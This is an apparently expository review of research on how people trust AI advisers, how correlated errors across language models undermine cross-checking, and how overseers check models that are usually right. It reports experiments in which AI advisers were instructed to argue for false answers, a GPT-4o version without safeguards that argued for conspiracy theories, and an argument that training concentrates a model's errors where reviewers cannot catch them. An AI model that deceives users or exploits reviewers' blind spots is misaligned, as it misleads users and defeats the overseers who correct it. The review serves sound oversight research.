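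Part of the truth's advantage came from conversations in which the AI adviser conceded. One question was about when a jar of sourdough starter was half full, given that the starter doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. Without conversations that ended in a concession, the truth's overall advantage falls to 81% against 73% and is no longer statistically clear. GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, although Jones and colleagues had by then dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. As models get better at following instructions, users may see them abandon false positions less often.

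People who resisted false answers also failed to learn from them. In the introductory conversations of Experiment 2, the unhelpful adviser persuaded only 53% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the helpful one. But in the final conversation, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 89% and the helpful one 90%. Participants were less sure of their answer to the final question.

### Ordinary assistants and users who can check

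An ordinary assistant is usually right, so the results for the helpful adviser are more relevant to most users. In Experiment 1, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 96% of participants when it then argued for a false answer, though there were only about two dozen participants and they were unsure of their own answers. In Experiment 3, such an adviser persuaded 67% of participants who were confident and right. Confirmed successes can therefore make the next error more convincing. A user who checks a system's answers to ordinary questions, finds them right and then asks an unusual question is in much the same position as these participants.

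In other ways, the experiments may exaggerate the danger. The advisers tried to persuade people and would lie to do so, while an ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes inadvertently and may correct itself when a user objects. People can also learn from an assistant that isn't trying to mislead them, as *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports. But assistants can be made to mislead people deliberately. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and complied with instructions to argue for conspiracy theories.

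The students in the first three experiments also earned nothing for right answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money makes people more careful. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, which the AI almost always got wrong, and they could decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With these payments, those who could consult the AI did so for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People with no access to the AI got 27% or 28% right. The payments made people somewhat more careful, but they would still have done better without the AI. Larger payments might have a stronger effect.

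Users of a real assistant can often look up the answer, which gives them the feedback that participants in Experiment 2 lacked. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Some of the questions, such as whether more people live in the northern or the southern hemisphere, take only seconds to check. But users have to feel a need to check, and persuasive advice can make them feel they don't need to. In Experiment 1, participants' average confidence in their answer to the final question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

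Some people check a chatbot's answers more when they have a reason to. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult, which was wrong on a random half of them. In one experiment with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%).

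To improve in this way, participants must have compared the chatbot's answers with their own reasoning more carefully. They couldn't have learned which problems it got wrong, because its errors were random. A general loss of trust can't explain the improvement either, because it would have made them reject more right answers too. The experiment doesn't show whether payment or feedback caused the improvement, and participants still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. These were also short problems that people could solve themselves, so checking took only some extra thought.

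## Judging a source when the right answer is never revealed

People who never learn the right answer can still compare a source's answers with their own beliefs or with other sources' answers. The first comparison is only as reliable as those beliefs, and the second can fail if the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

### Using one's own beliefs as the answer key

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish outcome-based updating of trust, which uses ground-truth feedback, from belief-based updating, which uses the fit between a source's claims and the listener's current beliefs. With belief-based updating, someone who hears a friend say that the Earth is flat becomes slightly more inclined to believe it and, at the same time, less inclined to trust the friend.

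The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a Bayesian model of this in 2003. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one calls any claim true with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the facts are. Let *h* be the listener's prior for the claim and *r* the prior that the source is reliable. If the source says that the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives

trust in the source = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

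belief in the claim = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

In *Reasoning about dissent*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2019) quote an example from Bovens and Hartmann's book in which *h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9. One report lowers trust in the source from 50% to 25% but raises belief in the claim from 30% to about 48%. The table extends the example to more independent sources of the same kind, all calling the claim true.

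| Sources so far | Belief in the claim | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 25% |
| 2 | 66% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 42% |
| 6 | 97% | 51% |

Trust falls at first because an unreliable source is three times as likely as a reliable one to make this claim (90% versus 30%). It recovers because each further report makes the claim more believable, which makes the first source seem more reliable. A surprising claim doesn't always lower trust. If unreliable sources called claims true only 20% of the time, the same first report would raise trust to 60%.

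Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether trust follows this U-shaped path. They asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months (32% on average) and how reliable economists were at predicting crashes (60%). Participants then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash. On average, they raised their estimate for the crash and lowered their rating of the economist. After two more economists predicted a crash, participants raised their rating of the first one again, although that economist had said nothing new. When biologists made a claim about salmon numbers in Norway that participants already thought likely, the ratings hardly moved.

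Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and accepted the same theories. They lowered their belief in the crash and their ratings of the economists, and lowered them more if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment with 100 other people, participants also revised their ratings appropriately when they didn't know whether the school was good or bad. People therefore seem to understand that agreement is weaker evidence when sources have something in common, at least when somebody tells them about the connection and asks for a new rating straight afterwards.

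### When a mistaken belief marks the answers

A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, closely related to the Beta-Bernoulli rule, also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. Suppose a person's prior for a source's accuracy has a mean of 67% and a weight of 3. A confirmed success would raise the estimate to 75%, and a confirmed failure would lower it to 50%. Without feedback, the new estimate is an average of these two figures, weighted by how likely the person thinks the report is to be true after hearing it. If the source asserts a claim that the person had thought 30% likely, the person's belief in it rises to 46%, and their estimate of the source's accuracy falls to about 62%.

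Without the right answer, a person judges the source against their own beliefs, and when those beliefs are wrong, they will count correct answers as errors. If the person thinks a true claim is only 5% likely and the source correctly reports that it is true, their estimate of the source's accuracy falls from 67% to 52%.

Von Sydow and colleagues summarise earlier simulations in which isolated agents started with 66% trust in a source and received ten reports about one claim. Agents that revised their trust did about as well as agents that kept it fixed, and somewhat worse when the source was very accurate. Revising trust gave no protection against a source that was usually wrong. Such a source first persuades the agent of a falsehood, then seems accurate because it keeps repeating what the agent now believes. Revising trust helped somewhat when the agents' initial belief matched how often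 claims of that kind were true.

Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated networks of 50 agents that could share their beliefs. Agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust caught up, and ended up ahead when the evidence was right 66% of the time. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust split into two camps, each treating the other's messages as evidence for the opposite. The agents had no motive to prefer either answer, so the split came entirely from judging sources by current beliefs. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* contains a related proof that somebody who follows Bayes' rule but isn't sure that a source works as described can show a form of confirmation bias.

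These simulations may be too pessimistic about users of AI systems. The agents heard about a single claim that they could not judge independently, whereas a chatbot's user sees answers to many questions and already knows some of the correct answers.

### Agreement where people feel sure

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people judge a model by the cases they feel sure about. They asked 301 participants to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. On each of the first 20 cases, most participants were confident and gave the same answer. Three versions of a model agreed with that majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but all three were right 70% of the time. Participants received no feedback and then judged ten harder cases, on which all three versions gave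 identical advice.

Participants who had seen the model agree with them every time switched to its answer on the harder cases more often than those who had seen it agree 40% of the time. The difference was about half a standard deviation. They also believed the model was more accurate, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

Using agreement in this way can be sound. If a person is right with probability *u* and a model with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions they agree with probability

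*um* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *m*)

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a model that guesses 50% of the time and with a perfect model 90% of the time, while someone who is guessing will agree with any model 50% of the time. It therefore makes sense for people to judge a model on the cases where they are confident, if their confidence is justified.

In Lu and Yin's experiment, the confident majority was wrong in six of the 20 cases. The version of the AI that always agreed with people made the same six mistakes. The version that agreed least was right in all six cases, though wrong in some others. It would have been the most useful partner because it could have corrected people's mistakes, but people relied on it least.

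This changed in a second experiment, in which 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Their reliance then depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model had no clear effect.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. An AI tool matched the participant's own prediction in nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much participants later relied on the tool, but without feedback, more agreement made them more confident in their own predictions. The small effect on reliance doesn't contradict Lu and Yin, because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure and told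 participants beforehand that the tool was well calibrated.

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people chose between advisers in two tasks, one about dots and one about dates. In both tasks, people without feedback preferred advisers who agreed with them, but they preferred more accurate advisers only in the dots task. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, they had no clear preference. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one. Agreement therefore seems to influence people mainly when they lack better evidence. The students without feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* could not use agreement to compare their advisers, because all the advisers agreed with them equally often.

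### What three sources reveal about one another

A person with no useful beliefs of their own can compare sources with each other. Suppose three sources, A, B and C, answer the same yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Nobody knows the accuracies or the right answers, but anyone can count how often each pair agrees.

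Write each accuracy as *p* and let *c* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a guesser and −1 for a source that is always wrong. Substituting this into the formula for agreement gives

2 × (agreement between A and B) − 1 = *c*(A) × *c*(B)

and the same holds for the other pairs.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

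Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of *c*(A):

*c*(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

One solution is *c*(A) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for A would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Two sources would not be enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

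But *c*(A) = −0.8 has the same square. It gives −0.6 for B and −0.4 for C, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the three agreement rates equally well. Asking more questions doesn't help, because three sources that are usually wrong produce the same patterns of answers as three good sources would if every correct answer were reversed. Agreement shows how strongly each source's answers are correlated with the truth, but not whether the correlations are positive or negative.

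Choosing between the two sets of accuracies takes outside information. Knowing that any one of the three sources is better than chance is enough, because the other two must then be better than chance as well. A few known answers also work. If somebody looks up one question on which all three sources agreed and finds that they were right, this result is 84 times as likely under the good accuracies (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504) as under the bad ones (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006). The person can also act as one of the three sources, if they have good reason to think their own judgements are better than chance.

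Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning since 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers without knowing the right answers. The method uses its current estimates of the error rates to infer the right answers, then uses the inferred answers to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats. Users commonly start from the majority answer, which amounts to assuming that most observers are usually right.

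The ambiguity is less serious when questions have more than two options and sources make different errors. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, two sources that are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on about 73% of questions, while two that are right 10% and 20% of the time agree on only 26%. Frequent agreement would then be good evidence of accuracy. But if one wrong answer attracts most sources, the question behaves much like one with two options.

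### When sources make the same mistakes

The calculation can go badly wrong if errors are not independent. Suppose A and B are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and C is a different model that is right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 66% of questions. The formula then gives *c*(A)² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, so the two copies appear perfect. C, the best of the three, appears to be right only 66% of the time.

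This can happen even when the sources aren't copies of each other. Suppose three systems each have the reliability profile from the first section, with 98% accuracy on ordinary questions and 20% on the one in ten that is unusual. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of question, any two systems agree 93% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 96.5%, but the true figure is 90.2%. On unusual questions, two systems are both wrong 64% of the time, and the method counts these shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

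Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, they will both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, this rises to 2.1%. The highest possible rate is 5%, which occurs when the worse model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

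### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They examined 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error.

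Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marking model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated better models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. People who judge a source by their own beliefs make the same two errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

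9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong together. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. These figures probably overstate the problem on clear factual questions, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

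Newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, however, and the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a user who compared them might have noticed that something was wrong.

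On some subjects, comparing answers would reveal much less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one to believe.

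Asking the same model again is not a reliable check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question. A model could consistently give the same wrong answer. In an exploratory check, these errors recurred across different companies' models more often than chance would predict.

Consulting models from different developers may do little to help a user avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. Part of the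 reason is that the correlation accounts for only about half of these shared errors. The rest would occur even if the errors were independent, so the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as how independent its errors are.

A model's name is also not a reliable guide to its origins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. The participants who discounted three economists from one school could do so because the experimenters had told them that the economists shared a school.

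Agreement between models is still some evidence that their answer is right. If two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right almost 99% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is right about 95% of the time, so agreement removes about half of the risk of error instead of nearly all of it.

Logic can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and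 reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent but reversed, like those of the three sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Known answers can expose these cases, but only if they cover the kinds of question that the models get wrong together. In the running example, a random sample of ten questions has a 35% chance of containing no unusual ones. Checking all ten answers would then suggest that the three systems can be trusted, and their agreement on unusual questions would still look like confirmation. An overseer who can research answers independently has a better chance of finding the problem by choosing which questions to check rather than sampling at random.

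## Overseers checking a model that is usually right

An overseer often has to accept or reject the work of a single model that knows more about the subject and is usually right. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which language models' summaries of clinical records contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that rate, a doctor checking such summaries would come across an invented statement about once in 68 cases. Qualified people do miss such errors. In one lawsuit, a lawyer filed citations of non-existent cases without noticing the error, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

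Training may make a model's remaining errors harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and reviewers can spot 60 of them. If training removes those 60, the model makes fewer errors, but reviewers can't spot any of the 40 kinds that remain.

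### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

"Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an encouraging early experiment in which people answered four-option questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from exams in many subjects. Others were about a 5,000-word story, which people did not have time to read within the five-minute limit.

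| Questions | People alone | Model alone (best result) | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer usually wouldn't. They reported learning part of the model's error boundary, coming to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. But they were still overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

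Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that participants may not have needed much skill at spotting the model's errors. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

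A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. If people working alone knew some answers and guessed the rest, their score of 57% means they knew about 43%. The model was also right 57% of the time when simply asked for an answer. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, the strategy would give 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know.

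The message counts are weaker evidence, because hard questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes. The number of messages also made no clear difference on the story questions, where people knew nothing beforehand. On those questions, some participants came closer to real oversight by asking the model for a quotation from the story and then looking it up.

People who answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest improve on its accuracy only as long as they know things it doesn't. Suppose a newer model is right on 98% of the questions that a person can answer. If the person knows 43% of the answers, they will correct the model on fewer than one question in 100. On the questions they can't answer, they will accept every error it makes. Their score will still be high because the model's is, so they could easily believe that they are overseeing it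 well.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues tested what people can do without such knowledge. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which had got exactly three of the four right when the researchers asked it beforehand. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimates. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

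Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer.

| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Always deferring to the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants avoided 72 of the model's errors but gave up about 103 of its right answers. Whether such a trade improves accuracy depends on how good the model is. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong answers that the overseer overrules, and *r* the share of its right answers that the overseer overrules. On two-option questions, the overseer does better than simple deference only if

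*w* / *r* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

To do better than accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, an overseer must overrule its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones. These participants managed about 2.1 times, which would have improved on accepting every answer only if the model had been right less than 68% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate for wrong answers must be more than 19 times the rate for right ones. An overseer who still caught 37.5% of that model's errors would have to overrule fewer than 2% of its right answers.

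Overseers are useful for more than improving accuracy, however. Someone who always defers will never notice that a model has got worse. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the participants prevented far more harm by correcting 72 wrong answers than they caused by rejecting 103 right ones.

In 20 of the 72 cases where participants found an error, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so they could have just followed it rather than questioned it. In 40 others, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

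Reading arguments for both answers may have helped. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, although the two groups' improvement didn't differ significantly. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, without making them correspondingly less accurate when it was right. Yet the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall than those of the other group, which trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. An average score can therefore favour a method that makes overseers worse at finding errors.

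### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

These participants spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web before giving a final estimate. Half also received research questions from GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word meant.

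GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who received the research questions were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. So on average, participants changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The research questions didn't help people find errors, perhaps because many of the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead to anything useful.

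Ten other people searched the web without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answers may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, but ten people are too few to establish this, and they were recruited separately.

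On average, the web research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each right answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. They also point to a related tendency, confirmation bias, which leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe. Participants may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

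Some gain in confidence is reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose a right answer contains five true claims, while a wrong one contains four true claims and one false claim. An overseer who is 75% confident in an answer, checks one claim at random and finds it true should become 79% confident. But if the answer is wrong, the check has a one-in-five chance of finding the false claim, which would reduce their confidence to zero. Averaged over many wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 63%.

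Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have misjudged the evidence. Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would web pages that were more misleading than participants expected. Easily found sources may be confusing on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they search without having seen the AI's answer.

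In *Confirmation Bias*, the 2026 conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues caution that the results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### Experts who noticed errors but kept their own ratings

People with relevant expertise might do better. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience and an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's rating and reasons for each aspect, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. In the instructions, the researchers told them to verify the AI's ratings rather than copy them, but did not mention that they had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points.

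The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with it as 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44% of the errors. They caught 51% of ratings that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. Experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings.

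These rates would be much less useful with a system that was rarely wrong. The researchers had altered more than a quarter of the ratings. If only 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, an expert with the same rates would catch 22 of them, miss 28 and object to 95 correct ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be correct. The researchers also kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video alone. Errors that take outside knowledge to recognise would probably be harder to catch.

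Experts changed their own rating in 21% of cases when the AI's rating was a planted error and in 17% of cases when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without revising their score. This may be reasonable, since an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own rating. But a developer who looked only at the revised scores would miss many of the experts' objections. In earlier experiments, by contrast, people rated an adviser as unreliable but followed it anyway.

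The AI also flagged things that the experts missed. One video on cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Seeing the AI's unaltered ratings reduced the experts' average error, measured against the reference ratings, from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researcher who set the reference ratings had seen the AI's comments, and the experts were rating the videos for a second time.

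### Checks with known error rates

Overseers may not need to judge a whole answer if they can rely on small checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is possible. They adapt the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

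In their main example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one is violated, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a violation, regardless of the model's output. In the web research experiment, by contrast, participants chose what to look up, so nobody knew how likely their searches were to expose an error.

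The method needs three numbers for each check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. In the schedule example, it is 1 − 1/*J*.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response when its claim is true.

A false claim can pass because the check missed the problem or because the person made a mistake. The chance that it passes one round is therefore at most

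*Q* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*Q* after each passed check. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For a *δ* of 5%, the score must reach 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

- The chance of accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the model adapts its answers.
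- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least *a* × *c* multiplied together over all the rounds needed, provided that they fit within the time available.

The first bound works like a limit on gambling winnings. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Similarly, when the claim is false, the average score can't grow from one round to the next, because the chance of failure offsets the gain from passing. The second bound accounts for the length of the review, since every extra round gives an honest model or a careful person another chance to slip.

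The method works well when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. To test a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks give at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a right one. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but it is harder, and if the person does it correctly only 94% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Zhang and colleagues assumed the reliability figures in this comparison rather than measuring them.

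Random checks work badly when an error could be confined to one item on a long list. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a *δ* of 5% and a person who does each check correctly 90% of the time, the organiser needs more than 300 checks to pass. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would be almost zero. Even with a model that always responds adequately and a person who is right 99.9% of the time, that chance would be only about 74%. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks, and a person who is right 90% of the time would miss a given conflict at most 1% of the time.

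To use the bounds, an overseer needs a justified value for each of the three numbers. The structure of the task can sometimes supply *q*, as it does for schedules and matrices, but a legal opinion or a research report seldom comes with a complete list of requirements. Researchers would have to measure *c* in people, but Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model as the verifier. An average success rate isn't enough, because the bound on false acceptance must hold even if the model presents accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely. The experts caught 44% of errors overall, for example, but only 29% of the smallest ones, and a model trained to satisfy reviewers might make mostly small errors. The value of *a* matters only for accepting true claims, so an overseer who doesn't know it can still limit false acceptances but might reject most of the model's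 good work.

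## What tests can tell an overseer about unknown errors

An overseer who can check only part of a model's work needs to know beforehand where the model is likely to go wrong. Testing it on questions with known answers helps, but a good score can hide mistakes on those questions and gives no information about kinds of question the test leaves out. Results can also differ greatly between tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score on an exam of questions that people find easy, but did worse than chance at choosing the better of two research proposals.

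### Asking an easy question more than once

Google's easy exam, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and pictures. In one question, the model sees some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

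The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4%. One weak model scored 19%, although it solved at least one question in nearly every family.

Repeating a question and varying it expose different errors. Suppose a model misreads a particular sign one time in ten. It will pass a single try 90% of the time but four tries in a row only 66% of the time. Another model may always read that sign correctly but always fail when one of the words is replaced with a longer one. An overseer can find this error by testing a variant with a longer word, but not by repeating the original question.

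The best models got about 3% of single answers wrong, but about 14% of their attempts at a whole family included a mistake. In those attempts, very roughly four in five answers were still right. An overseer who tried one question from such a family once would usually see a correct answer and move on. All five models got at least one answer right in every family, so they could do each kind of task, but not reliably.

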